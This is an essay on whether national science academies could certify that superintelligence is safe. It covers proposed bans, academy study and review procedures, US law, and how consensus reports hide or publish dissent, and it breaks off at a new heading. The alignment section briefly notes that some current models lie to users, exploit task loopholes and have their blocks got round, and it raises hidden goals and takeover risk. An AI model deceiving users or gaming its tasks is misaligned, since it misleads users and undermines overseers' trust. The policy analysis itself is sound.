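# National academies of science as judges of whether superintelligence is safe

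## The proposal to wait for scientific consensus, and why academies are candidates to declare it

Superintelligence is AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It does not yet exist, but several leading AI companies intend to build it, and a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators want governments to forbid them from doing so. Some want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. Somebody would have to declare that scientists had reached that agreement. One candidate is a national academy of science, a body of scientists that elects its own members and advises its country's government and public.

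### The Statement on Superintelligence

The idea reached a wide public in October 2025 through the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute is a think tank, dating from 2014, that works on extreme risks from new technologies. Its statement calls for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, to remain in force until two conditions hold:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and
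2. support from the population at large, for which the drafters' phrase is "strong public buy-in".

Tens of thousands of people have signed the Statement. The institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the first signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. In a US poll the institute released with the Statement, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

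The Statement does not name a judge, describe a procedure, or set a level of agreement that would count as broad. Its signatories also do not all have the same standard of safety in mind. Bengio, in a comment released with the Statement, asked for AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, applied a looser test in a podcast debate, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He compared superintelligence with medicines and aircraft, whose makers must satisfy independent scientists that the product is safe enough and that its benefits outweigh its harms. A scientist could conclude from the same evidence that a system passed Tegmark's test but failed Bengio's.

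The podcast's host paraphrased the first condition as a consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely", but the Statement uses the stricter phrase "will be done". A method that is safe when used carefully would not satisfy the condition if the company about to use it were likely to skip precautions. Read literally, the condition requires scientists to judge whether a technique is safe and to predict how particular developers will use it.

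### What scientists would have to agree about

The central technical problem in the first condition is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* explains why this is hard. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence. A modern AI system's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, which are set by an automated training process rather than by programmers. The resulting system is largely opaque. Nobody can say with certainty why it made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training, and nobody can edit the weights by hand to give it a chosen goal.

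The weakness of the methods is already visible in today's models. Users can word requests to get output that the developer tried to block, and some models exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users. People can recover from these failures. Scher and colleagues expect the tougher ones to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not undo a mistake, so the most informative test would be too dangerous to run.

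Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who argued against Tegmark in the podcast debate, raised a similar difficulty. He said that to learn whether superintelligence is safe, researchers would have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a constrained setting. Ball sees this as an objection to the ban, because a government that allowed only one approved group to do the research would create a monopoly, which could itself be dangerous. It is also a problem for any judge of safety, who must reason from weaker systems to stronger ones unless somebody has already built superintelligence.

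Scientists are far from agreement in either direction. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked researchers at top AI conferences what would follow if AI outperformed humans at all tasks. Of those who answered, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and the rest put the chance lower. When the moderator asked Ball for his probability of doom, he said 0.01%, but he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot and did not take the concept seriously.

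### Who decides under the proposals so far

Legislators who took up the idea of a ban in 2026 mostly dropped the conditions for lifting it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Its ban is permanent, so there is no condition for anyone to certify. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines the forbidden technology as AI that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition sets a lower threshold than the Statement does, since a system could match people in many fields without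 outperforming every human in nearly all of them.

The bill also contains a temporary pause on "advanced" systems, which are those whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. A new Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board, made up of AI experts, would give the department independent scientific and technical advice. But the department would write the rules and give final approval before a company could release a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' summary includes no role for an academy.

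The bill has poor prospects in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Even if it passed, a later Congress could repeal the "permanent" ban. Members voting on repeal would want to know what scientists then thought of the danger, so the ban would only postpone the need for someone to judge it.

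The British counterpart, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, was drafted by a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI. It would make developing superintelligence a crime with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The Home Secretary would decide which further capabilities count as steps toward superintelligence, what precautions developers must take and when to order a company to stop. The minister would have to take into account the best available scientific and technical evidence when setting those precautions, and would have to present a reasoned assessment to Parliament and review it at least every six months. The draft does not provide for a scientific advisory board, consultation with the Royal Society or a condition for lifting the ban. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type that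 very rarely becomes law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it.

Two narrower U.S. Senate bills would assign the judgment to other bodies. Senator Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction of new data centers until Congress enacted legislation that safeguards the public from AI, which leaves Congress to judge its own work. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced systems.

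Designs for an international prohibition still include ways to lift it. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, potentially for decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of solved alignment problems and "an established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Their outline puts an Executive Council in charge of the agreement, with the two countries as its first members, but does not describe a scientific body that would certify the consensus.

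Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. One option in the paper for ending limits on AI is a council of AI safety experts, appointed by the signatories, who would need its approval before relaxing the limits. Finke sees trouble if the council has to estimate the overall likelihood of catastrophe. A government might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious in general, and would then regard the council's power as a limit on its sovereignty. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems that the signatories chose in advance. That would leave less to dispute, but the list might turn out to be wrong.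 Finke instead recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify the conditions for resuming development.

Tegmark would rather have a regulator modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. The company would carry the burden of proof, and experts with no money at stake would decide. Ball replied that such regulators do not work that way. The aviation authority checks that turbines and other parts meet detailed technical standards, and does not ask a manufacturer to prove that its aircraft will never crash. This objection has force, because no comparable standards exist for a superintelligent system. A licensing agency could apply such standards once they existed, but whether the science is mature enough to supply them is closer to the questions that governments already send to academies.

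Academies are not the only candidates to declare a scientific consensus. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues that no genuine mechanism exists for forming scientific consensus on AI policy and that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should provide one. The United Nations has since set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) and Oxford's AI Governance Institute doubted that any single institution could lead the world to agreement on AI's risks, because the requirements conflict. Unlike a conference or a newly appointed panel, an academy has an established routine for turning a government's question into an agreed written answer.

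### What a national academy is

Congress chartered the US National Academy of Sciences (NAS) in 1863 and required it to investigate and report on any scientific subject whenever a government department asks. The NAS is nonetheless a private, nonprofit organisation. It and its sister academies for engineering and medicine form the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (the National Academies), which carry out studies under the 1863 charter.

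The Royal Society, in London, is two centuries older and more independent of the state. It was founded in 1660, holds a royal charter and is a registered charity. It serves as the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences and advises ministers, but it also chooses many of its own subjects.

Both organisations honour scientists and advise governments, but these activities are largely separate. Existing members elect new ones, mainly for distinguished original research, so a chemist elected for discoveries about proteins has shown no particular skill in judging AI. When an academy gives advice, it appoints a small group to study the question, and at the National Academies many of the people in these groups are not academy members. A verdict on superintelligence would therefore come from perhaps a dozen or two appointed experts, under the academy's name, without a vote of the membership.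 A government could ignore this advice unless a law provided otherwise, as some American statutes do. Both academies have already published reports on AI.

### The case for an academy

Suppose a government enacted a ban that included the Statement's first condition and asked its national academy to determine whether scientists had met it. The academy's finding would be a safety verdict. It would need to be both sound and believed, because a careless verdict could end the ban too early if everybody believed it, and a sound one would leave the ban in place if nobody did. The case for giving an academy this task therefore needs all of the following premises.

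1. An academy can gather the competent people. Scientists tend to accept an invitation from a body whose membership they regard as an honour, and the academy can look beyond its own members and beyond computer science, to people who understand security, statistics or the conduct of large organisations.
2. It can keep them disinterested. Academies sell no AI and issue no licences, and the experts on a National Academies committee serve without pay and disclose their financial interests.
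3. It can report disagreement truthfully. Committees set out their reasoning in writing, outside experts review the draft, and at the National Academies a member who rejects the result can publish a dissenting statement.
4. It can see the evidence. Much of what matters about the most capable models is secret, but the National Academies have carried out classified studies for defence and intelligence agencies, so they know how to work with material that they cannot publish.
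5. It can answer the question that matters. The NAS charter extends to any subject of science, and a government could put the ban's own condition to a committee word for word.
6. People will believe it, abroad as well as at home. Academies earned their reputation long before there was an AI industry, and those of rival powers have sometimes spoken together: in 2005 the American, British, Chinese and Russian academies all signed a joint statement on climate change.

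## How an academy produces a consensus report

The US National Academies would most likely judge the safety of superintelligence through a consensus study, in which an appointed committee investigates a question and agrees on findings and recommendations. The sponsor pays for the study and helps frame the question, the committee writes the report, outside experts review the draft, and the institution decides whether to publish it. Federal law sets some of these arrangements, and the Academies' own rules set the rest.

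### The stages of a National Academies study

A study begins with a statement of task, the written charge that fixes which questions the committee may answer. Staff and members of the Academies' boards draft it with the sponsor and agree on the study's duration and cost. The task, work plan and budget then go for approval to the executive committee of the board that governs the National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm. According to the National Academy of Engineering, this review often leads to changes, and occasionally the Academies turn a study down.

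The National Academies might decline a request to determine whether superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". Their current principles rule out work "for which an evidence base is insufficient" and commit them to avoiding projects that require value judgments. The request could conflict with both rules, since nobody has built such a system and people disagree about how safe it would need to be. The Academies might more readily study how well current alignment methods work, which would be useful but would not settle whether the condition for lifting a ban had been met.

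The National Academies' *NRC Report Development Procedures*, which includes a 2005 booklet for new members, describes how a committee is chosen once the task is ready. Staff collect suggestions widely and propose a slate. Sponsors may suggest names but cannot choose members. After several levels of internal review, the president of the NAS approves a provisional committee, usually of about 10 to 20 people, and the Academies post the names with short biographies for public comment. This comment period is an outsider's main chance to influence who serves. A campaign group could object that a committee on superintelligence had too many members with ties to AI companies, or a company could object that no member had trained a large model. At their first meeting, the members discuss their interests and opinions in private, and the Academies may still add or remove people before making the appointments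 final.

The committee then gathers information, mostly in public. It hears witnesses at meetings that the Academies announce in advance, and anyone may read the written material that outsiders submit. The Academies can close meetings that involve classified, proprietary or personal information. They have no laboratories, so committees rely on testimony and published research. A committee on superintelligence would depend heavily on tests that AI companies had designed and run.

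The committee works out its conclusions in closed meetings, which only its members and the Academies' own officials, staff and agents may attend. The Academies later post a brief summary that lists who was there, what topics they discussed and what documents they had, but not what anyone argued or concluded. Closing the meetings is meant to protect members from political pressure, lobbying and the sponsor's influence. It also means that outsiders can never follow how the committee got from the evidence to its findings, and must judge the reasoning by what appears in the report.

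Individual members often draft chapters, and staff do research and combine the drafts, but the whole committee is the author and is responsible for the conclusions. Members who cannot accept the result may attach a dissent. Until publication, committee members may tell a journalist the task, the names of the members, the sponsor and the cost, but nothing about the findings. A committee that became alarmed halfway through its work would therefore have no ordinary way to tell the public before the study was finished.

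### What the reviewers check

When every member is content with the draft, it goes to a second group of experts for report review. The committee does not know who wrote which comments. Reviewers receive the complete draft together with the statement of task. In their guidelines, the National Academies ask them whether the draft:

- answers every part of the task without going beyond it or beyond the committee's expertise,
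- supports its conclusions and recommendations with evidence, analysis and argument,
- admits where the evidence is uncertain or incomplete,
- identifies conclusions that rest mainly on value judgments or on the committee's collective opinion, and gives reasons for them, and
- keeps an impartial tone and considers other viewpoints.

Under the guidelines, reviewers are not asked whether they agree with the findings. A reviewer who thought superintelligence was too dangerous to build could still accept a report that reached the opposite conclusion, if its argument was sound and it answered the question. The published report names the reviewers, but this does not mean that they endorse its verdict.

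The rule against exceeding the task would have a large effect on a safety verdict. Suppose a committee was asked only whether an alignment method worked in laboratory tests, and it came to believe that the method worked but that companies in a race would apply it carelessly. Reviewers could properly object to a finding about the companies as outside the task. The published verdict would then be favourable and correct but would omit the committee's greatest worry. A committee can petition the governing board's executive committee to change its task, but the board may find that members chosen for the old question are the wrong people to answer the new one.

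The committee must respond to each comment but need not accept it. One or two independent monitors decide whether the responses are adequate and may ask for more revisions. When they are satisfied, they recommend the report for approval. The Academies' Office of Peer Review makes the final decision, so the committee cannot publish the report on its own authority. Reports that involve classified information, legal questions, or recommendations to reorganise an agency or change a law may undergo further institutional review.

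Sponsors cannot suggest changes. Under the 2005 procedures, officials and members of Congress could receive a briefing up to 24 hours before public release, which gave them time to prepare a reply but not to alter the text. The drafts, the reviewers' comments and the committee's responses stay confidential even after publication, so the public would have no record if a strong warning became a mild one during review.

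### The law on using the Academies' advice

The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, at 5 U.S.C. 1014, turns several of these practices into legal conditions. It forbids a federal agency to use advice from a committee that the NAS created under an agreement with an agency, unless:

1. no agency or federal officer actually managed or controlled the committee;
2. the Academy published the members' names and brief biographies and gave the public a reasonable opportunity to comment, beforehand if that was practicable and immediately afterwards if not;
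3. the Academy made its best efforts to balance the membership fairly, to exclude relevant conflicts of interest except unavoidable ones that it disclosed, and to make the report its own independent judgment;
4. the committee held its data-gathering meetings with outsiders in public, and the Academy made available the written material they presented;
5. the Academy published brief summaries of the closed meetings and the final report itself; and
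6. after publication it named the principal outside reviewers.

The openness rules exempt matters that the Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold, including properly classified information and trade secrets. If the full report would reveal such matters, the Academy must publish an abbreviated version. Evidence about the most advanced AI systems will probably often fall under this exemption, so an agency could lawfully act on a verdict whose main evidence the public had never seen.

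The law also leaves much to the Academy's judgment, including what counts as fair balance and which conflicts are unavoidable. Because it regulates only how the Academy produces advice, an agency may lawfully use a mistaken report. Its wording covers only committees created under an agreement with an agency, so a study paid for entirely by a foundation would fall outside it. It also does not restrict what Congress may rely on. Legislators who wanted these safeguards for every safety verdict would have to write them into the ban.

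The rule grew out of a dispute over laboratory animals. For decades the Academies had produced a guide to their care, which institutions with federal health funding had to follow. In the early 1990s a committee of 16 began to revise the guide. It held public forums but kept its deliberations closed, and the Animal Legal Defense Fund and two other groups sued for access. They relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires committees that advise the government to open their meetings, keep detailed minutes and make their documents available. The act applied to committees that an agency "established or utilized". The government and the Academy argued that an agency does not "utilize" a committee unless it manages or controls it, and no agency had controlled this one.

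A district court first refused to order the committee to admit the groups, and the committee held its final meeting four days before the federal appeals court in Washington was due to hear their challenge. The case went back to the district court, which accepted the argument about management and control, but the appeals court reversed that decision in January 1997. Judge Silberman (1997), in *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Shalala*, relied on an earlier Supreme Court case about the American Bar Association, which vets candidates for judgeships. The Supreme Court had held that the act did not cover that private association, but had described NAS committees as a model example of what Congress meant to cover. Congress had created the Academy to obtain advice, and the government paid for the work. Silberman concluded that the guide committee was subject to the act, although the Academy had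 warned that open meetings would inhibit candid discussion and compromise its internal review.

The Academy appealed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 4 November 1997. A House subcommittee held a hearing the next day, and both chambers had agreed to an amendment by the middle of the month, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Congress exempts two public bodies from advisory committee act* (1997). The U.S. Congress' *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997* (1997) removed the Academy's committees from the 1972 act and imposed the conditions above instead. The exemption applied retroactively to 1972, except for advice that was already the subject of a lawsuit. The Academy kept its closed deliberations, and the public gained a legal right to know who sat on a committee, who reviewed its report and most of what outsiders told it. Congress's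 speed shows how much it then valued the arrangement, but the arrangement rests on an ordinary statute, which a later Congress could change as quickly.

### The Royal Society's route

The Royal Society uses a similar process with fewer formal rules. Its Fellows elect the governing body, the Council, from among themselves. The Council's standing Science Policy Committee decides what policy work the Society takes on. For a major report, the Society appoints a working group, a separate panel reviews the draft, and the Council approves the result.

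The Royal Society's *Geoengineering the climate* (2009), which assessed proposals to cool the Earth deliberately, illustrates the procedure. The working group had 12 members, only five of them Fellows, and included an economist, a lawyer and a social scientist as well as climate researchers. It invited outside submissions. Seven reviewers read the draft, but the Society did not ask them to endorse the conclusions, and they did not see the final version. The Council then approved the report. Because the Royal Society's elected leaders give final approval, a safety verdict would commit them more directly than it would the leaders of the National Academies, where monitors and a specialist review office approve the finished study.

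The Royal Society publishes less about members' interests than American law requires of the NAS. Its standard statement, which it also used for its recent project on AI in science, is that members served as individuals and "declared any potential conflicts of interest". The statement doesn't include what they declared or what the Society did about it. Readers can sometimes work out what the interests were from the members' biographies. *Shale gas extraction in the UK* (2012), a review of hydraulic fracturing by the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, had a working group of eight. According to their biographies in the review, one member was a former head of safety at BP, another advised on shale gas as a consultant, and a third was a director of a company promoting the extraction of gas from coal. Such people know the industry, and some may have been indispensable, but the list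 of members and their biographies includes no explanation of why the two academies considered these ties acceptable.

No British statute corresponds to 5 U.S.C. 1014. A minister may use the Royal Society's advice whether or not the society published provisional names, invited objections, took evidence in public or identified its reviewers. It does some of these things by choice. An academy can also adopt stricter rules. The Royal Academy of Engineering's older *Procedures for the Production and Review of Proactive Academy Reports and Statements* allowed three weeks for objections to the proposed members and required the final report to summarise their interests. If every expert Fellow had a strong vested interest in a subject, the academy could appoint a working group with no expertise in it and have the group take evidence, as a parliamentary committee does. If the Royal Society were to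 judge whether superintelligence is safe, Parliament would have to decide whether to rely on such voluntary rules or make them a condition of using the verdict.

### How far AI moves during a study

The 2005 booklet gives the usual length of a National Academies study as six months to two years. The Royal Society's working groups have taken similar periods. Its prospectus, *Science Policy Centre 2010 and beyond*, reports that the geoengineering group spent a year weighing the evidence and that a study of innovation in services took 18 months. The fracking review was much faster. The Royal Society announced it on 1 March 2012, with the members already chosen, and published it on 29 June (Royal Society 2012). That review considered only the risks of one established technique, and not whether Britain should extract shale gas at all.

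American studies have no standard price, so staff and the sponsor agree on a cost for each one before the committee is formed. Members are reimbursed for expenses but not paid a fee, so most of their labour does not appear in the budget. A government deciding about superintelligence would probably worry more about delay than about cost.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continues, time horizons will double five times during an 18-month study, growing by a factor of 32.

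| Length of study | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (the fracking review) | 1.1 | about 2 times |
| 6 months (short National Academies study) | 1.7 | about 3 times |
| 12 months (the geoengineering review) | 3.3 | about 10 times |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times |
| 24 months (long National Academies study) | 6.7 | about 100 times |

METR found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. If a committee started work today and published its report in 18 months, and time horizons kept growing at the current rate, the best models could by then handle tasks of about 860 hours, or roughly five months of full-time work. Much of the report's evidence would concern systems that developers had long since replaced.

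A time horizon measures how long a task a model can manage, so a model with 32 times the horizon is not 32 times as dangerous. The answers to some of a committee's questions, such as whether a hidden goal can be reliably detected, may also change more slowly than the models do. The trend describes an industry that is free to build, and an effective ban on large training runs, such as Scher and colleagues propose, should slow it and might give a committee all the time it needed. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls only for a prohibition on superintelligence itself, so companies could keep improving their systems up to that line while the committee worked, and the timing problem would remain.

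Delay is also more harmful when the committee finds that a method is safe than when it finds that none is safe enough. If the approved method fails on more capable models that appear before publication, the outdated report could help to end the ban too soon. If the committee approves no method and researchers then invent a better one, the outdated report prolongs the wait.

The Academies may change a study's scope or revise a draft to keep up with a fast-moving technology, although a substantial change of scope needs the consent of every sponsor. After publication they make only minor factual corrections. Even if the science has moved on, they must carry out a new study to reach a different conclusion. A safety verdict would therefore stand under the Academies' name until another study replaced it. A committee could limit the harm from an outdated verdict by stating which systems its findings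 covered and what discoveries would overturn them.

### Rapid expert consultations

The National Academies have a faster format, created for the COVID-19 pandemic. The White House science office and the health department needed answers within days, so the Academies set up a standing committee that could take one question after another. The committee first met on 11 March 2020 and within a month had produced 11 rapid expert consultations, which are short written answers by the committee and additional experts. The National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats* describes them as the first of their kind. At the rate of AI progress that METR estimates, AI models' time horizon would grow by only about a fifth in a month.

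Much of the speed came from having a committee in place before the questions arrived, so the Academies did not have to negotiate a long task and recruit a new group each time. Independent experts still reviewed every document under the Report Review Committee, which also oversees ordinary studies, but they did so on an accelerated schedule. Working this fast leaves less time to search the literature, hear from critics and argue over disputed points. The public also has to comment on a standing committee's members without knowing every question they will later have to answer.

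The government was closer to this work than it is to a normal study. The standing committee drew up its first list of questions with the sponsors, who then kept sending it assignments. Officials could also consult the experts informally by telephone. This closeness was useful in a pandemic, but if the same government wanted a ban on superintelligence lifted, opponents would ask what its officials had told the experts on such calls.

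Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the committee, called each consultation a snapshot of what scientists knew at one moment. A rapid consultation suits a question such as whether a newly released model can get around a safeguard that an earlier full study relied on. An academy could keep a standing committee on AI to answer such questions and warn the government when a safety verdict was out of date. Lifting the ban based on a rapid consultation alone would be far riskier. Health officials who acted on a mistaken snapshot in 2020 could often change course when the next one arrived, but a government that had allowed someone to build an uncontrollable superintelligence might be unable to reverse its mistake.

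## What an agreed report shows about agreement among experts

The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for broad scientific consensus, and the National Academies publish consensus studies, but "consensus" does not mean the same thing in both phrases. The Statement is about what scientists in general think. A consensus study contains what a committee of perhaps 15 people was willing to publish. Anyone relying on a safety verdict would have to keep three claims apart:

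1. most experts in the field believe that superintelligence will be safe and controllable;
2. every member of the committee believes it;
3. the committee has agreed to publish it.

An agreed report is direct evidence only that the committee agreed to publish it. Even proof that most experts on AI agree would not show that they are right, because they might all have relied on the same flawed test. In his review of the philosophy of consensus, Boaz Miller separates the question of when a consensus belongs to a whole community from the question of when it is a sign of knowledge.

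### How a committee can publish what its members do not believe

Members sometimes reach agreement by leaving out what they disagree about. *Minority Reports* (Dang 2023), a philosopher's case for publishing dissent, gives an example from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The scientists who wrote its fourth assessment could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea levels, so they omitted that contribution. All of them could then accept the text, including those who expected the seas to rise faster. Their projections turned out well below the rise that followed.

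In 2002 the philosopher Philip Pettit described a stranger result that voting can produce, which the blog post *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarises. Suppose three members agree that superintelligence will be safe only if an alignment method is reliable and developers use it carefully.

| Member | The method is reliable | Developers will use it carefully | Superintelligence will be safe |
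|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the committee votes on each premise and then draws the logical conclusion, it will publish a favourable verdict that two of its three members reject. If it votes only on the conclusion, it will publish an unfavourable verdict, even though a majority accepts each premise needed for a favourable one. No member has reasoned badly in either case. A committee that writes its report chapter by chapter could fail to notice that majority votes on the premises and on the conclusion would conflict.

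### The right to dissent

A notice in the National Academy of Sciences' *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980) sets out the terms on which a committee member may publish a dissenting statement. The statement appears exactly as the member wrote it, without editing by the committee or staff or review by outside experts. The Academy does not endorse it or take responsibility for it. The National Academies' current statement of principles, *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, does not mention dissent.

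Nobody appears to have published a count of dissents in National Academies reports, but journalists who covered the Academies in the 1980s called dissents rare. The nearest figure is from the US National Institutes of Health, which ran panels on disputed medical questions from 1977 to 2013 and allowed minority reports. According to Dang, the panels produced more than 160 consensus reports and only three minority reports.

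A 1988 report on the use of laboratory animals was one of the Academies' rare cases of published dissent. Mervis predicted a minority report in *Animal Testing Dispute Splits NAS Panel*, after the committee's 15 members had met nine times and begun to attack one another personally. The report drew two dissents, from opposite sides. According to The Scientist's *Government Briefs*, the physiologist Arthur Guyton wrote that the animal rights movement had to be stopped, and the campaigner Christine Stevens wrote that the report should do more to protect animals. The chairman, Norman Hackerman, wrote in a preface that the Academy had allowed the statements because consensus might never be possible on some issues.

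Two members also dissented, this time together, from *Responsible Science*, a 1992 report on research misconduct. In the National Academies' *Minority Statement* (1992), Howard Schachman and Keith Yamamoto objected that the report's tone was unfair to scientists and institutions, that its definition of misconduct was ambiguous, and that it gave too little attention to how institutions should respond to allegations and to conflicts of interest. They especially criticized the category "other misconduct", which they thought blurred the line between fraud and questionable practice. Most of these objections concern definitions and emphasis. A committee on superintelligence could split in the same way over what "controllable" means, even if its members agreed on how the systems would behave.

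The rarity of dissent may mean that members usually agree, that they dislike disagreeing in public, or that the text already takes their objections into account. The last happened in the Many Smiles Collaboration, a psychology project that Dang describes. Its 21 laboratories included supporters and opponents of the theory that facial expressions influence emotions. The organisers promised to publish any substantial dissent alongside the results, but nobody needed to write a dissent, because the main paper could cover the remaining disagreements.

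### BEIR III, the report that the Academy withdrew and rewrote

The 1980 radiation report shows how much disagreement an agreed text can hide. In the autumn of 1976 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the Academy to update its 1972 assessment of the harm from low levels of radiation. The new report was called BEIR III because it was the third in a series on the biological effects of ionizing radiation.

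The committee of 22 scientists had good evidence that high doses cause cancer. The EPA needed to know about low doses, for which there was little reliable evidence, so the members had to choose a curve that connected high doses to low ones. They considered three curves, in which D is the dose and a and b are numbers that scientists estimate from data.

- In the linear model, the excess risk of cancer is aD. Halving the dose halves the risk, and no dose is entirely safe.
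- In the pure quadratic model, the excess risk is bD². Halving the dose cuts the risk to a quarter, so small doses do very little harm.
- In the linear-quadratic model, the excess risk is aD + bD². The curve is nearly straight at low doses and bends upward as the dose rises.

The choice matters little near the doses that scientists have observed and a great deal far below them. Suppose that 100 rads (the rad was then the usual unit of absorbed dose) cause 100 extra cancers in some large population. Suppose also that the two terms of the linear-quadratic model contribute equally at that dose, which is close to one of the fits that the committee considered. The models then give these numbers of extra cancers:

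| Model | 100 rads | 10 rads | 1 rad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Linear-quadratic | 100 | 5.5 | about 0.5 |
| Pure quadratic | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

More data could not easily settle the question. Cancers caused by radiation look the same as other cancers, so researchers can detect them only as an excess over the natural number. Fabrikant (1981) calculated in *Controversial Issues Confronting the BEIR III Committee* that if 1,000 exposed and 1,000 unexposed people are enough to test for the excess at 100 rads, researchers would need about 100,000 in each group at 10 rads and 10 million in each at 1 rad. A tenfold cut in dose requires a study a hundred times larger because the excess shrinks in proportion to the dose, while random variation in the natural cancer rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of people studied.

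The survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan were the only large group whose whole bodies had received a wide range of radiation doses, and the committee could not agree on how to interpret their records. The Hiroshima bomb released many neutrons, which complicated the comparison with x-rays and gamma rays. The Nagasaki data had less of this problem but covered fewer survivors. Death certificates from Nagasaki suggested little effect at low doses, while the local cancer registry's data fitted a straight-line relationship between dose and cancer.

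In October 1977 the subcommittee responsible for cancer voted to use the linear model for every cancer except leukemia. Its chairman, Edward Radford, later wrote that the members never examined the scientific basis for that choice in detail. The Academy's staff wanted the report finished in 1978, and Radford had decided to save time by not reopening conclusions that matched those of 1972. The vote was an agreement to proceed, and the members then spent a year drafting, assuming it had settled the matter.

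The Academy released the report in May 1979. It stopped distribution after learning that a significant number of committee members thought the cancer section did not reflect the full range of their opinions. A group of seven members restated the section, with Jacob Fabrikant leading the discussions, and the whole committee reviewed the new text. Neither Radford nor Harald Rossi, the strongest advocate of the pure quadratic model, was in the group.

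Philip Handler, the Academy's president, sent the new version to the EPA on 22 July 1980. It contained estimates from all three models. Most members preferred the linear-quadratic model. For x-rays and gamma rays, they treated the linear model as an upper limit on the risk and the pure quadratic model as a lower limit. Handler wrote in his letter that the members, whatever their own preferences, agreed that the report treated each interpretation fairly. The report they had agreed to publish described their disagreement. Handler defended the delay as better than giving "the false impression of a clear consensus where none exists".

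Radford and Rossi both dissented. Radford argued that studies of many different populations gave consistent results when scientists compared them on a straight line, and that animal experiments were a poor guide to the shape of the curve in humans. He also objected that his colleagues had used leukemia data to set the curve for all other cancers, although leukemia develops differently. Rossi argued that theory and experiment counted against the straight line, and that the most plausible estimate for x-rays and gamma rays was lower than any in the report. He feared that regulators would adopt the report's highest estimate.

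The number of dissents still understates how divided the committee was. A third member, Edward Webster, accepted the linear-quadratic model but published a separate comment on how the committee applied it. He wrote that arbitrary adjustments had raised the preferred estimates for solid cancers about threefold, and that some of the linear estimates were too high to take seriously. Marylou Ingram and Charles Mays also signed the comment. The National Academy of Sciences labelled it "not a dissenting statement", so the official count of dissents remained two.

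A committee on superintelligence would face a similar problem, since it would have to reason from today's AI systems to far more capable ones. Its members could agree on every test result and still disagree about what the results imply for those later systems. The EPA could work with a range of estimates because it was setting exposure limits and could choose how cautious to be. A government deciding whether to lift a ban needs a yes or a no. Under the Statement's first condition, a report like BEIR III would amount to a no. If the experts needed three models to state their views, and the models gave very different results on safety, there would be no broad consensus and the ban would stay.

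### Why experts might hide their disagreements

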